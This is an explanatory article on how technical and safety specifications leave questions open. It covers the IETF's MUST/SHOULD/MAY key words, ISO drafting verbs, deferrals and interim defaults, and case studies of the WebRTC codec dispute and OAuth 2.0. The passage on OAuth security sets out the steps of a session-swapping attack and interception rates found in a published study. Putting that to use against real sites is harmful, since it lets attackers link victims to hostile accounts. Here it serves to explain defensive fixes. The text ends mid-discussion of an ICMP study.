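# Deliberately unresolved questions in safety specifications and what implementers do with them

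## What is a deliberately open question in a specification?

A specification sets out what a product, process or organisation has to do. Examples include a technical standard for web browsers and a company's written policy on when it may release an AI model. The implementer is whoever puts the specification into practice, such as a programmer, a manufacturer, an AI company or, where the specification contains rules for how an AI model should behave, the model itself. Implementers conform to a specification when they meet every requirement in it. A product that conforms can still do harm, either because the writers didn't foresee the danger or because they saw it and left the matter to the implementer.

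A deliberately open question is one that the writers knew about and chose not to settle in the text. Its importance depends on who writes the specification and who has to follow it.

### Who writes specifications and who uses them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no members, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. The groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of voting. The results appear as numbered documents called RFCs (originally "Requests for Comments"), which software developers, equipment makers and network operators adopt voluntarily. In its introduction for newcomers, the IETF says it has no power to control "or even patrol" the internet.

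The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes itself as a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft standards for products, test methods and management systems. It shares its procedures with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. Under the current Part 1 of their joint Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), a final draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members who vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. National bodies may then republish the standard as their own. ISO/IEC (2021) point out in Part 2 of the Directives, which contains the drafting rules, that an ISO standard creates no duty to follow it. A law or contract that refers to the standard can create one.

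A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. The company typically names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help make a biological weapon, at which it promises stronger safeguards. The same company writes and implements the framework, so it will make any choices it leaves to the implementer.

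### Four ways to leave a question open

Suppose several companies are writing a specification for AI agents that work on people's computers, and they want a rule about agents asking the user before deleting files. They can leave the question open in at least four ways.

A specification could make asking optional by stating that the agent MAY ask before it deletes files. An agent would then conform whether it asks about every file or deletes a folder of family photographs without asking.

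The writers could make asking a recommendation by saying that the agent SHOULD ask. They would then expect it to ask unless its developer has a good reason not to. One developer might exempt temporary files that the agent created a minute earlier, which seems sensible. Another might exempt all files because customers find the questions tiresome. Whether that second agent conforms depends on how carefully its developer considered the exemption, and a user who has lost a year's accounts has no way to find that out.

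A delegated value is a limit, criterion or method that the text requires but leaves the implementer to choose. In the example, the agent MUST ask before deleting any file above a size that the implementer chooses. The duty to ask is now firm, and the writers have chosen file size as the measure, although a small file can matter more than a large one. Only the threshold is open. One developer could set it at one megabyte and another at ten terabytes, and both agents would conform. Ten terabytes is more than most personal computers hold, so on those computers the second agent would never ask before deleting a file.

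In a deferral, the writers promise to answer the question later. For example, they might write that the agent MUST ask before deleting any file above a certain size, and that the next version of the specification will set the size. Anthropic did this when it promised to define some of its safety levels later. Writers can also defer to somebody else, such as another committee or a regulator.

A deliberately open question differs from accidental ambiguity, where the writers thought they had settled a question but readers find two meanings in the answer. If the rule is that an agent MUST ask before deleting a file or folder, a developer may wonder whether asking once is enough for a folder of ten thousand files, a case that perhaps nobody in the working group considered.

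Deliberate and accidental gaps have different remedies. ISO/IEC let a committee issue a correction only for an error or ambiguity "inadvertently introduced" that could lead people to apply the document incorrectly or unsafely. A question left open on purpose doesn't qualify, so closing it would presumably take an amendment or a full revision, with new drafts and new votes. Testing laboratories and certification bodies can also request a quick clarification, but it may not change any of the document's provisions. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a vague phrase is a drafting mistake or the only wording that two opposing camps would accept.

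### What applies until somebody settles the question

The deferral in the example doesn't specify what an agent may do after the specification is published but before a size is set. The "default while open" is whatever the text allows or forbids until the question is answered, and it can matter more than the answer.

The writers could add to the rule that, until the next version sets the size, an agent MUST NOT delete any file, or they could add that until then it MAY delete files without asking. Either way, they leave the same question open and make the same promise to settle it.

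Suppose the working group cannot agree on a number and the next version comes out three years late. Under the ban, no conforming agent has destroyed anyone's files. Users have had to tidy their own disks, and developers have had to sell a product without a feature customers want, so they have good reason to press the working group for a decision. Under the permission, agents have been deleting files unasked for three years. A developer whose agent already deletes freely gains nothing from a limit, and may well argue against a strict one when the working group finally discusses it.

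The ban also has a weakness when the specification is voluntary, because a developer who finds the ban absurd can abandon the whole document, including any other protections in it. An intermediate default, under which the agent asks before every deletion until the size is known, would annoy users but might keep more developers following the specification.

If the writers add no default, the result is probably close to the permission. A tester can't check a duty to ask above a certain size if the specification doesn't state the size. ISO/IEC tell committees to include only requirements that can be verified objectively, and they forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as too subjective. A requirement whose limit hasn't been set yet is even more clearly unverifiable.

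A deferral also needs a trigger, meaning a date or event by which the writers have to settle the question. "The next version" is a weak trigger because nothing obliges the working group to publish another version. "By 1 March 2028" is firmer. The writers could also tie the decision to an event, such as the first time a conforming agent gains access to files that several people share. This forces a decision when the danger grows, but someone has to notice that the event has happened and admit it. If the writers still have no answer when the trigger arrives, the default applies.

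### The IETF's key words

The capitals in the example follow an IETF convention. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), known as RFC 2119, defines a few words so that other writers can adopt the definitions by including one sentence near the start of their own documents.

MUST marks "an absolute requirement of the specification", and REQUIRED and SHALL mean the same. MUST NOT marks an absolute prohibition.

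SHOULD, or RECOMMENDED, means that "there may exist valid reasons in particular circumstances to ignore a particular item". Bradner requires the implementer to understand the full implications and weigh them carefully before choosing a different course. SHOULD NOT advises against behaviour that may sometimes be acceptable or even useful, and the same condition applies.

So SHOULD is much stronger than the everyday word, at least on paper. According to *MUST, SHOULD and MAY* (2026), a chapter of an online course on technical standards, an implementer who departs from a SHOULD has to be able to explain their reasoning, and the consequences as they understood them, if asked. Under a MAY, they don't have to explain their choice. That seems a fair reading of what Bradner intended, but his definition doesn't require implementers to write their reasons down or show them to anyone. The finished product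 may not show whether its developer considered the clause carefully or never read it.

MAY, or OPTIONAL, means that an item is "truly optional". One vendor may include it because a particular market requires it or it improves the product, and another may leave it out. Bradner again adds a condition, and this one is binding. A product without the option MUST be prepared to work with a product that has it, perhaps with reduced functionality, and a product with the option MUST be prepared to work with one that lacks it, except for the feature itself. The condition keeps the two products working together, but it doesn't help the user in the file example, because an agent that never asks can still exchange data with one that always does.

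Bradner wanted writers to use these imperatives "with care and sparingly", and only where products need them to work together or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm, for example by limiting how often a computer resends data. Writers must not use them to force a particular method on implementers when the products would work together without it. Someone writing a safety rule could therefore cite this advice for or against strict words, since Bradner discouraged them in general but accepted preventing harm as one of two good reasons to use them.

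He also asked specification writers to explain what happens to security when someone does not follow a requirement or recommendation. The IETF's steering group, the IESG (2025), returned to this point in its own guidance on the key words. The explanation is needed because the effects of ignoring a MUST or a SHOULD can be "very subtle", and most implementers were not present for the discussions that produced the specification. In the file example, a bare "SHOULD ask" gives a developer little to weigh. The writers could help by adding that agents sometimes mistake a user's only copy for a duplicate, and that some storage systems cannot recover a deleted file.

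The rules for key words were themselves accidentally ambiguous. Bradner had written that the words "are often capitalized", which left readers unsure whether a lower-case "must" was also binding. Twenty years later, Leiba (2017) specified in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* that the words have their special meanings only in capitals and otherwise have their normal English meanings. That document is RFC 8174, and together with RFC 2119 it forms Best Current Practice (BCP) 14. Leiba added that writers do not have to use the key words and that plenty of binding text does not contain them. A reader who searches a specification only for capitalized words will therefore miss some of its requirements, and possibly some of its open questions.

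In an individual proposal to the IETF, *Simplified Language for Specifying Interoperability*, Thomson (2025) argued for keeping MUST and discouraging the other requirement words, saying that they are either redundant or hide unsolved problems in getting products to work together.

### ISO's verbs

ISO and IEC draw similar distinctions with lower-case verbs. "Shall" expresses a requirement, which anyone claiming conformance must meet. "Should" expresses a recommendation, a course the committee considers particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" expresses permission, and "can" expresses possibility or ability.

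| Meaning | IETF (BCP 14) | ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | MUST, REQUIRED, SHALL | shall |
| Recommendation | SHOULD, RECOMMENDED | should |
| Permission | MAY, OPTIONAL | may |
| Possibility or ability | no key word | can |
| Constraint from outside the document | no key word | must |

Two rows of the table are easy to misread. "Must" is the IETF's strongest word, but it doesn't express a requirement in an ISO standard. ISO and IEC reserve it for constraints that come from elsewhere, such as a country's laws or a law of nature; one of their examples is that fish must keep a balance of salt and water in their bodies. The difference between "may" and "can" matters for safety. "The agent may delete files" gives permission, while "The agent can delete files" only describes an ability, so a developer who reads the second as permission has made a mistake. "May not" is even more confusing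 because it could mean either a prohibition or the absence of a duty, and ISO/IEC tell drafters to avoid it.

"Should" carries less weight in ISO's system than in Bradner's. Bradner requires implementers to understand and weigh the implications before departing from a recommendation, but the definition in the ISO Directives does not. A manufacturer can therefore ignore an ISO recommendation without a reason and still conform, though this may not protect it in court. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in the newsletter of KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety standards, warned that judges and contractual partners might still conclude that a manufacturer ought to have known and followed such non-binding content. They advised committees to decide clearly whether they need a requirement and, if not, to consider leaving the content out.

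The Directives have no special verb for a delegated value, but they regulate the practice. A standard may list characteristics that the supplier can choose freely, provided that the supplier states the choice, for instance on a nameplate or label. If a standard requires suppliers or purchasers to state values that it does not fix, it must also specify how to measure and state them. Under these rules, the developer of the ten-terabyte agent in the file example would have to print that figure where buyers could see it. For complex products, ISO and IEC prefer a published list of performance data to an exhaustive set of performance requirements, but they call this approach "not acceptable" for health and safety requirements.

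ISO and IEC are much more willing to leave the method open. Wherever possible, committees are to state what a product has to achieve and let the manufacturer decide how. In their example of a table, a design requirement would be that it has four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would be that it passes certain tests of stability and strength. The choice of method and the choice of a file size both count as delegated values, but their effects are very different. The maker of a three-legged table still has to pass a test that somebody else set, whereas the developer who picks the file size also decides how hard the test will be.

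### Documents for matters that are not yet ripe

Sometimes the whole subject is unsettled, and a committee has to decide whether to publish anything. ISO and IEC offer three kinds of document short of a full International Standard.

A Technical Specification covers a subject that is still under development or on which the committee does not yet have enough agreement. It may contain requirements. Committees often use it as a fallback when they cannot resolve all the technical issues in time or when the final draft of a standard fails its vote. Publishing one instead of a standard requires a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote. This resembles a deferral of an entire document, since people can use the specification immediately while the committee gathers feedback, and it may later become a standard.

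A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need. It too may contain requirements, and a simple majority is enough to publish it. The committee can write the text itself or adopt one that an outside organisation has already published. Neither kind of document may conflict with an existing International Standard, but ISO and IEC allow competing documents of the same kind on the same subject. Two groups of experts could therefore answer the same question in opposite ways, and an implementer could choose between them.

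A Technical Report is purely informative. It can include survey results or a description of the state of the art, but it cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so an implementer has nothing to conform to.

How long such documents may stand depends on their review periods, which are changing. The table compares the 2024 edition of Part 1, which set out ISO's system of periodic reviews (ISO/IEC, 2024), with the 2026 edition.

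| Document | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Review within 5 years; no limit on confirmations | First edition up to 5 years; each confirmation adds up to 12; no limit on confirmations |
| Technical Specification | Review within 3 years; one confirmation and a life of 6 years recommended | Same as International Standard |
| Publicly Available Specification | Review within 3 years; one confirmation; life of 6 years, then proposal to withdraw unless converted | Life of up to 6 years, then conversion or automatic withdrawal |
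| Technical Report | No review period specified | Same as International Standard |

The 2026 edition took effect on 5 October 2026, but the new review system starts only in May 2027, according to the letter announcing the changes (ISO, 2026). From then on, each document will have a "stability date", until which users can expect it to stay unchanged. The committee must review the document before that date and then confirm, change or withdraw it, though it may also act sooner.

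For a Technical Specification, this loosens the trigger considerably. The older rules required the committee to review it within three years and recommended a life of six years, which gave the committee some encouragement to decide. Under the new rules, a Technical Specification published in 2027 and confirmed once, in 2032, could stand unchanged until 2044 while still officially a stopgap. The rules for a Publicly Available Specification have become stricter. It was already limited to six years, but reaching that limit used to lead to a proposal to withdraw it. Now it is withdrawn automatically unless the committee has converted it into another type of document. It therefore has both a trigger and a default, and anyone who wants to keep the text has to act before the six years are up.

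## Why do the writers of a specification leave questions open?

The working group in the file example could have left the size unset for any of four reasons. The members may not know yet what size would protect people. They may think the right size varies, because a wedding photographer's files are far larger than a bookkeeper's. They may each have an answer but disagree. Or they may think somebody else, such as the user or a legislature, should decide. The published text could look the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. More research could help a group that lacks the facts, but not one whose members have made up their minds and need to compromise.

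### The writers do not know the answer yet

Waiting to settle a question makes sense if the better answer prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose a wrong answer would do 40 units of harm, and the writers would have a 50% chance of getting it wrong if they decided today. The expected harm of deciding now is 20 units. If a year of trials would cut the chance of error to 10%, the expected harm would fall to 4 units. Waiting is then worthwhile only if leaving the question open for that year does less than 16 units of harm.

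The default while the question is open matters so much because it largely determines the interim harm. In this illustrative example, if agents may not delete anything for the year, the harm might be 3, mostly from cluttered disks and annoyed customers. The total for waiting is then 7, much less than the 20 for guessing. If agents may delete freely, the harm might be 25 from lost files. The total for waiting is then 29, and the group would have done better to guess.

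The calculation also assumes that somebody runs the trials. If nobody does, the chance of error is still 50% after a year's delay. Waiting also helps less when mistakes are easy to correct. If an error would do only 10 units of harm because the next version could quickly repair it, the benefit of the trials falls from 16 to 4.

Standards are often revised. *State of the Art on Semantic IS Standardization, Interoperability & Quality*, by Folmer and Verhoosel, describes a study in which 40% of the standards from ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology had changed over the years, though nobody knows how many of the changes corrected mistakes.

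Delay can also make a decision harder to reach. Tineke Egyedi, a Dutch standardisation researcher, discussed this problem in OpenForum Europe's interview series *Meet the Fellows*. A committee that writes a standard early has to guess how the technology will develop, while one that waits until products are on sale has to deal with companies that have interests to defend. She usually prefers the early standard. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic draws nearly the opposite lesson from uncertainty, arguing against early binding commitments by AI companies.

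Waiting does not always reveal which answer is best. In *The Impact of Competing Committee Standards*, Egyedi recounts a dispute about this. The economist Knut Blind had argued in 2008 that rival standards should be allowed to compete for longer when it is unclear which technology is better. Egyedi and her co-author Koppenhol replied that technical merit seldom decides such contests, and that the winner usually owes more to alliances, marketing and having products in the shops. They pointed to the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD video discs, in which, according to press reports, consumers delayed buying for fear of choosing the loser. The researchers West and Fomin then criticised Egyedi and Koppenhol for inferring too much from a single case, a fight over document formats.

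### The right answer varies with circumstances

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared two ways of writing a law. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide in advance what is allowed. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, that is decided only when somebody applies the law. (ISO uses "standard" in a different sense.) Rules usually take more effort to write, because lawmakers have to work out the answer first, while standards usually take more effort to use, because drivers and judges have to work it out each time.

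Suppose a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and none to apply, while each case-by-case decision takes 5. Leaving the wording open then saves effort only if there are fewer than 20 cases. If 300 developers each work out their own file size, they use 1,500 units between them on a question that the working group could have answered with 100.

But the working group doesn't bear the 1,500, so it can save itself effort by leaving the question open even when this increases the total. Folmer and Verhoosel quote a similar point by Egyedi and two colleagues about poor-quality standards, that the people who have to deal with the defects are sometimes not the people who made the decisions.

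When people's situations vary, there is more reason to leave a question open, because any single answer will be wrong for some of them. Suppose a fixed size does 1 unit more harm per case, on average, than a size chosen for each case. The rule's total burden is then 100 units plus 1 per case, and it breaks even at 25 cases instead of 20. If the extra harm is 5 or more units per case, the rule never breaks even.

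Kaplow also separated when to fix the content from how detailed it should be. A rule can be complicated, so a working group that knows photographers need a different size from bookkeepers can specify both sizes. Variety justifies an open question only when the writers can't list the relevant circumstances, or when listing them would take more work than it saves.

Under the laws Kaplow discusses, a judge eventually decides what counts as excessive speed, and the ruling guides later drivers and judges. A developer who picks a file size under a voluntary specification is usually accountable to nobody and doesn't have to publish the reasoning, so the next developer has to start from scratch.

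Sometimes leaving a question open does no harm. *WebRTC Video Processing and Codec Requirements* (Roach, 2016), part of the IETF's rules for video calls between web browsers, requires software to cope when a shared window changes size during a call, but lets each application decide whether to resize the frame or scale the picture. Two callers can make different choices and still see each other.

A specification that tries to suit everyone can offer far too many choices. Folmer and Verhoosel describe a comparison of electronic order forms for the textile trade, in which an order had to carry 22 pieces of information. Universal Business Language, a format for all industries, offered 2,893,732 possible places to put them. A profile, which is a version restricted to one kind of use, reduced this to 36 by settling questions for one trade that the general format left open.

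### The writers disagree

People who disagree about principles can still settle practical questions. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Cass Sunstein (1995) described how participants in legal disputes agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on the fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreement on specific cases from agreement on abstract wording, such as "freedom of speech", which people with opposed views can write into a constitution together. A working group could do either. Its members might all accept that an agent MUST respect the user's property, and leave each developer to decide what that means. Or they might all accept that an agent MUST ask before deleting the only copy of a photograph, some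 because of privacy law and others because of angry customers. Neither text settles the argument about principle, but a developer who reads the photograph rule knows what to do. A divided group should therefore try to agree on specific cases before it falls back on vague wording.

The IETF's procedure gives some help to a group that seems deadlocked. According to Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, rough consensus depends on answering objections, however many supporters a choice has. Resnick imagines a chair who asks whether everyone is happy with format A, then with format B, hears complaints about both, and concludes that the group is deadlocked. The chair should have asked, "Can anyone not live with choice A?", because many of the complaints would turn out to be matters of taste.

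The group has to consider a serious technical objection but may reject it for good reasons. So a hundred supporters can't override five people whose warning about network congestion nobody has answered. Once a handful of experts have answered an objection, they may proceed even if a hundred newcomers repeat it.

ISO also bases its standards on consensus, which it defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity.

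Under both systems, adding an option is an easy way to satisfy an objector. Resnick condemns one form of this as "horse-trading". Two camps stop objecting to each other's proposals and "put them both in", which leaves the group with two unanswered technical objections instead of one.

### The dispute over video in web browsers

An IETF working group faced this temptation when it wrote the specifications for WebRTC, a technology for making video calls directly from a web browser. A codec compresses video for sending and decompresses it on arrival, so two browsers need a codec in common to exchange video. The group had to decide which codec every browser must have.

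*VP8 MTI* (Alvestrand and Grange, 2013) argued for VP8, Google's royalty-free codec. It warned that if the group required no codec, others would decide the matter outside the standards process, and products might not work together. *H.264 as Mandatory to Implement Video Codec for WebRTC* (Burman, Isomaki and colleagues, 2013), written by people from companies including Ericsson, Nokia, Microsoft, Cisco and Apple, argued for H.264, whose users may have to pay royalties.

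Shortly before the group met in Vancouver in November 2013, Cisco announced a free H.264 module and promised to pay the licence fees. Lazar (2013) reported in *WebRTC Video Codec Unresolved*, on the technology site No Jitter, that the offer failed to break the deadlock. Among other objections, open-source developers complained that they couldn't modify the module and build it into their own programs. The meeting ended without a decision.

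In *Video codec selection* (2013), a discussion on the IETF's rtcweb mailing list, one participant said that having no consensus would leave companies doing as they preferred, and that a SHOULD would do the same. Another disagreed, and proposed that products MUST support at least one of the codecs and SHOULD support both. That would have put some pressure on companies, but a product with only VP8 and a product with only H.264 would both have conformed, even though they could not have exchanged video. By the end of the month, participants were discussing an option numbered 15. Stidolph (2014) reported in *WebRTC Video Codec Debate* that a straw poll found them still divided in January 2014.

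In November 2014 the group agreed that browsers must support both codecs, and Roach wrote this into the specification as a MUST. Bortzmeyer (2016), in *RFC 7742*, described a long and bitter discussion and called the choice more political than technical. The agreement resembles the horse-trading that Resnick had condemned five months earlier, but it closed the question for browsers, and any two conforming browsers could exchange video. Each browser maker, however, had to support a codec that it might not have chosen.

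All four main browser makers eventually supported both VP8 and H.264, although a commenter on BlogGeek.me, a blog about WebRTC, had predicted that Microsoft would not add VP8 just because the IETF had written down a MUST. Mozilla had added H.264 to Firefox in October 2014, using Cisco's module. Google added it to Chrome in 2016, and Microsoft added VP8 to Edge in 2017. Apple introduced WebRTC in Safari in 2017 with H.264 but did not add VP8 until 2019. Safari therefore did not conform for about a year and a half, and the IETF had no power to make Apple comply. The MUST may not have been decisive for the other companies either, since each had a commercial reason to let its users call everyone else's.

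### Products that conform but do not work together

In *Difficulties implementing standards*, Egyedi and Dahanayake (2003) examined several information technology standards and found that parallel options were one cause of incompatible products, along with errors, ambiguities and inconsistencies. Egyedi then asked a panel of experts what causes such incompatibility and published their views in *Experts on Causes of Incompatibility between Standard-Compliant Products* (2007) and later papers. Folmer and Verhoosel list the fourteen causes from this work, which fall into four groups.

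| Kind of cause | Causes on Egyedi's list |
|---|---|
| Deliberate openness | Too many options and parameters; unclear how to handle options; uncertain compatibility of non-binding recommendations |
| Faults in the text | Errors, ambiguities and inconsistencies; ambiguity of natural language; missing details that only insiders know; poor structure; unclear status of a companion book |
| Scope and other standards | Over-ambitious, complex standards; backward compatibility; too many standards; interference between standards |
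| Conduct of companies | One company pushing a weak specification; partial implementation or deviation |

Three of the fourteen causes on the list concern choices that the writers deliberately left to implementers. The list doesn't measure how often each cause occurs, however, and Folmer and Verhoosel found some of the experts' classifications questionable. Egyedi suspected that the ideal of consensus was also partly responsible, because it can leave a standard with too many options.

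She didn't propose abolishing options. Her suggestions included stating what kind of option each one is, explaining the effects of implementing it or leaving it out, and publishing profiles that limit the combinations. She also wanted developers to test their products against each other, and committees to reconsider how much consensus they need.

### The decision belongs to somebody else

Writers leave some questions open because they lack the authority to settle them. Whether people may use a codec without paying depends on patent holders and, if they sue, on the courts. The WebRTC group could not settle that by consensus, so it deferred the decision for products other than browsers, such as phone apps, which must support both codecs for now. Roach explains that if "compelling evidence" arises that one codec is available royalty-free, the group plans to reconsider, intending to keep that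 codec mandatory and make the other optional. The default is clear, but the trigger for reconsidering is weak because it has no date and the group did not define "compelling evidence".

Existing law can also limit the writers. Egyedi notes that under European tender rules, a public authority that asks for a particular standard must also consider products that meet the same need by other technical means.

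Writers who say that a decision isn't theirs should be able to name whose it is and give it to that person. If users should decide how much risk to take with their own files, the rule should be that the agent MUST let the user set the size. Leaving the size to the developer gives the decision to someone with no better claim to it than the working group, and possibly a worse one, since an agent that interrupts people less is easier to sell.

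### Can openness hide a refusal to decide?

A group can offer any of these reasons when it only wants to avoid an argument. For example, it may say that a question needs more research because that sounds better than admitting that two of its largest members would leave if the question were settled. The writers then publish on time, and implementers and users have to deal with whatever goes wrong.

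Forcing an answer is risky too. Resnick warns that when a group gives up on a difficult discussion and goes with the majority, people take sides faster and dig in next time. An early answer can also be wrong. Folmer and Verhoosel cite WAP, an early system for bringing web pages to mobile phones, as a standard that came ahead of its market and failed. The standard for text messages came after the GSM phone network had matured. But in the OpenForum Europe interview, Egyedi called early internet standardisation "ideal", because other developers needed a common platform to build on.

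The writers' motives are hard to know, but they can make their reasons easier to believe by naming the missing fact, saying who is looking for it and setting a date for the decision. They can also accept a default that puts them at a disadvantage. For example, developers who ask for more time are easier to believe if they accept a ban on deleting files in the meantime than if they want permission to delete freely.

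## What did implementers of internet standards do with the choices left to them?

The WebRTC group eventually settled its argument about video codecs, but other IETF working groups published standards with important choices still open. Researchers and later working groups recorded what developers did with those choices. The record for OAuth 2.0 is one of the longest, because the standard left many choices open and a very large number of websites adopted it.

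### OAuth 2.0, a framework with missing parts

OAuth lets one service use a person's data at another service without learning the person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. The printing service, called the client in OAuth, sends her browser to a server that the photo site trusts. She logs in there and approves the request, and the server sends her browser back to the printing service with a short-lived code. The printing service exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that gives it temporary access to the photos.

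Hardt warned in RFC 6749 that a framework with so many optional parts was "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations". The document also left a few necessary parts partly or fully undefined, such as how a client registers with a server and how it finds the server's addresses. Until somebody wrote stricter profiles, developers would have to configure each client by hand for each server. RFC 6749 set no condition for when the gaps had to be filled, and in the meantime developers could fill them however they liked.

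Two recommendations mattered especially for security. One was that the connection SHOULD use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, when the server sends the browser back to the client with a code or token. Hardt explained that requiring it with a MUST would have been "a significant hurdle for many client developers" at the time, and warned that leaving TLS out could severely harm security.

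The other concerned a value called "state", which the client sends with its request and expects to get back. If the client ties the value to the user's browser, it can tell whether a response belongs to a request that browser started. Hardt required clients to protect themselves against forged requests but only recommended using "state" to do it.

### What developers built

Every implementer of OAuth 2.0 had made the decisions that the specification left open, "whether intentional or not", according to *So you implemented an OAuth 2.0 API* (Parecki, 2015). Parecki wrote that most implementations did not work with each other, but were often similar enough that a developer who knew one could learn another without much trouble.

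Sun and Beznosov (2012), in *The Devil is in the (Implementation) Details*, had already found large differences between three major providers.

| Choice | Facebook | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a client use an authorization code twice? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where may the server send the user back to? | Several domains | Addresses on an approved list; several domains for clients using Google's JavaScript kit | One domain |
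| Does the provider issue refresh tokens, which renew access? | No | Yes | Only with permission for offline access |

The final text allowed only some of these differences. Refresh tokens were optional, but Hardt required servers to reject a code that a client presents a second time. Sun and Beznosov ran their tests before the RFC was final, so the companies they studied had built on drafts.

Hammer (2012), the editor of those drafts, had left by then. After leading the work for over five years, he resigned as lead author and editor in June 2012 and took his name off the specification. He explained why in a July blog post, "OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell". He could name no single cause and called it "a case of death by a thousand cuts".

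One of Hammer's complaints was that version 2.0 had dropped the digital signatures of version 1.0 and relied on TLS alone. *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell* (Sporny, 2012), a message to a web payments mailing list, includes an excerpt in which he says this. Hammer also predicted that a developer with a deep understanding of web security would probably build something secure, but that most developers probably would not. *OAuth* (Manico, 2015), a talk to web security specialists, later quoted this prediction.

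### How secure were the results?

Sun and Beznosov published evidence on this three months after Hammer's post. They took Google's list of the 1,000 most visited websites and selected the 96 English-language sites where people could log in with a Facebook account. They couldn't see the sites' code, so they recorded browser traffic during logins, designed attacks and tried them on every site.

On 32% of the sites, an eavesdropper on the same network, such as open Wi-Fi in a café, could have intercepted the access token. About half of the sites encrypted their ordinary login forms, but only 21% encrypted the address that received the Facebook login. The researchers didn't know why, but suggested that developers may have assumed Facebook's encryption covered the whole exchange.

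On 34% of the sites, an attack called session swapping worked:

1. The attacker starts logging in to the site with the attacker's own Facebook account, and intercepts the login credential before the site receives it.
2. The attacker hides the credential in a web page.
3. A victim opens the page, and the victim's browser sends the credential to the site.
4. The site logs the victim in to the attacker's account. If the victim then adds a credit card, the attacker has an account with the card linked to it.

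The "state" value prevents this, because the value from the attacker's login doesn't match the one in the victim's browser. The specification only recommended using a "state" value, and these sites had left it out.

The study's larger numbers have less to do with the recommendations. An attacker could impersonate a user on 64% of the sites, and 9% identified people by their Facebook profile, so the attacker needed only the victim's public account number. Developers were using OAuth to verify who a person was, but OAuth lets a person grant access to data and does not define how to verify identity. An attacker could also steal tokens on 91% of the sites, but only after finding another flaw that let them run a script on the site's pages or in the user's browser.

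Some developers reintroduced a security flaw that Facebook had fixed. Facebook's software development kit used to store access tokens in a cookie, where eavesdroppers could read them. In December 2011, Facebook changed the kit to stop this, which broke the login on sites that relied on the cookie. Many of those sites' developers responded by saving the token in a cookie themselves or putting it in a web address.

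Sun and Beznosov blamed design decisions, some by the IETF and some by the providers, that traded security for simplicity. They also said this simplicity allowed OAuth logins to spread so quickly. That is the best argument for leaving TLS as a SHOULD in 2012, since developers might have rejected a stricter OAuth and used a private scheme or asked users for their passwords instead.

*1000 Ways To Die In Mobile OAuth*, a paper for the 2016 Black Hat security conference, found that 89 of 149 mobile apps using OAuth implemented it incorrectly and were vulnerable. The paper traced the mistakes to steps that were critical for security but confusing or unspecified for mobile developers.

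### How the IETF closed the gaps

The IETF filled one of the gaps in OAuth 2.0 with a protocol that lets clients register automatically. So many other additions followed that *Map of OAuth 2.0 Specs*, a chapter of an online guide, calls the full list "somewhat overwhelming".

The biggest change to the security choices came in January 2025, more than twelve years after the original specification, when Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025) published *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700). They explain that attackers were still exploiting known weaknesses, most of which earlier guidance had discussed.

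| Question | RFC 6749 (2012) | RFC 9700 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the response to the client be encrypted? | SHOULD use TLS | MUST NOT travel unencrypted over a network |
| How does a client stop forged requests? | Protection required; "state" recommended | Protection required, by one of three named methods |
| How closely must the return address match the registered one? | Partial registration allowed | MUST match exactly, apart from one exception for apps |
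| May a user type their password into the client? | Only if trust is high and nothing else is available | MUST NOT |
| May the server put the access token straight into a web address? | Yes, with warnings | SHOULD NOT, unless the client prevents the known attacks |

When a standard settles an open question late, systems that follow the new rules may not work with existing ones. Lodderstedt and colleagues admit this, so they only recommend that implementers upgrade "as soon as feasible".

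The rule on encryption could probably have come sooner. Hardt's reason for the SHOULD was that TLS was hard for developers to deploy. In late 2015, a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt began giving away the certificates that websites need for TLS, which removed much of the difficulty. But RFC 6749 set no condition for revisiting the question, and the MUST NOT came nine years later.

A new version of OAuth is still being written. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) combines the original with its updates and removes the features that RFC 9700 describes as insecure. It also states that OAuth is not a protocol for proving a user's identity. The September 2026 draft was the sixteenth revision, and the working group planned to send it to the IETF's steering group in December. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni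 and colleagues, 2026), also a draft, gives advice on threats that researchers have discovered since the earlier documents were published.

### When nobody knows there is a choice

OAuth developers could see from the word SHOULD that they had a choice. An experiment with students shows what happens when a specification doesn't mark its gaps, although the gaps in that case were accidental ambiguities rather than questions left open deliberately.

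In 2021, Jane Yen of the University of Southern California and her colleagues presented a system called SAGE at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks. For this work, they examined programs that students in a graduate networking course had written from Jon Postel's 1981 specification of the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP). Computers use ICMP to report network problems and to answer a "ping", a short message that checks whether a machine is reachable.

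Of the 39 programs, 24 answered a ping from a Linux computer correctly, one didn't compile, and 14 had errors. A single program could contain several errors.

| Error | Faulty programs, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Wrong values in the internet (IP) header | 8 |
| Wrong values in the ICMP header | 8 |
| Wrong content in the reply | 6 |
| Wrong checksum, or reply dropped by the operating system | 5 |
| Bytes in the wrong order | 4 |
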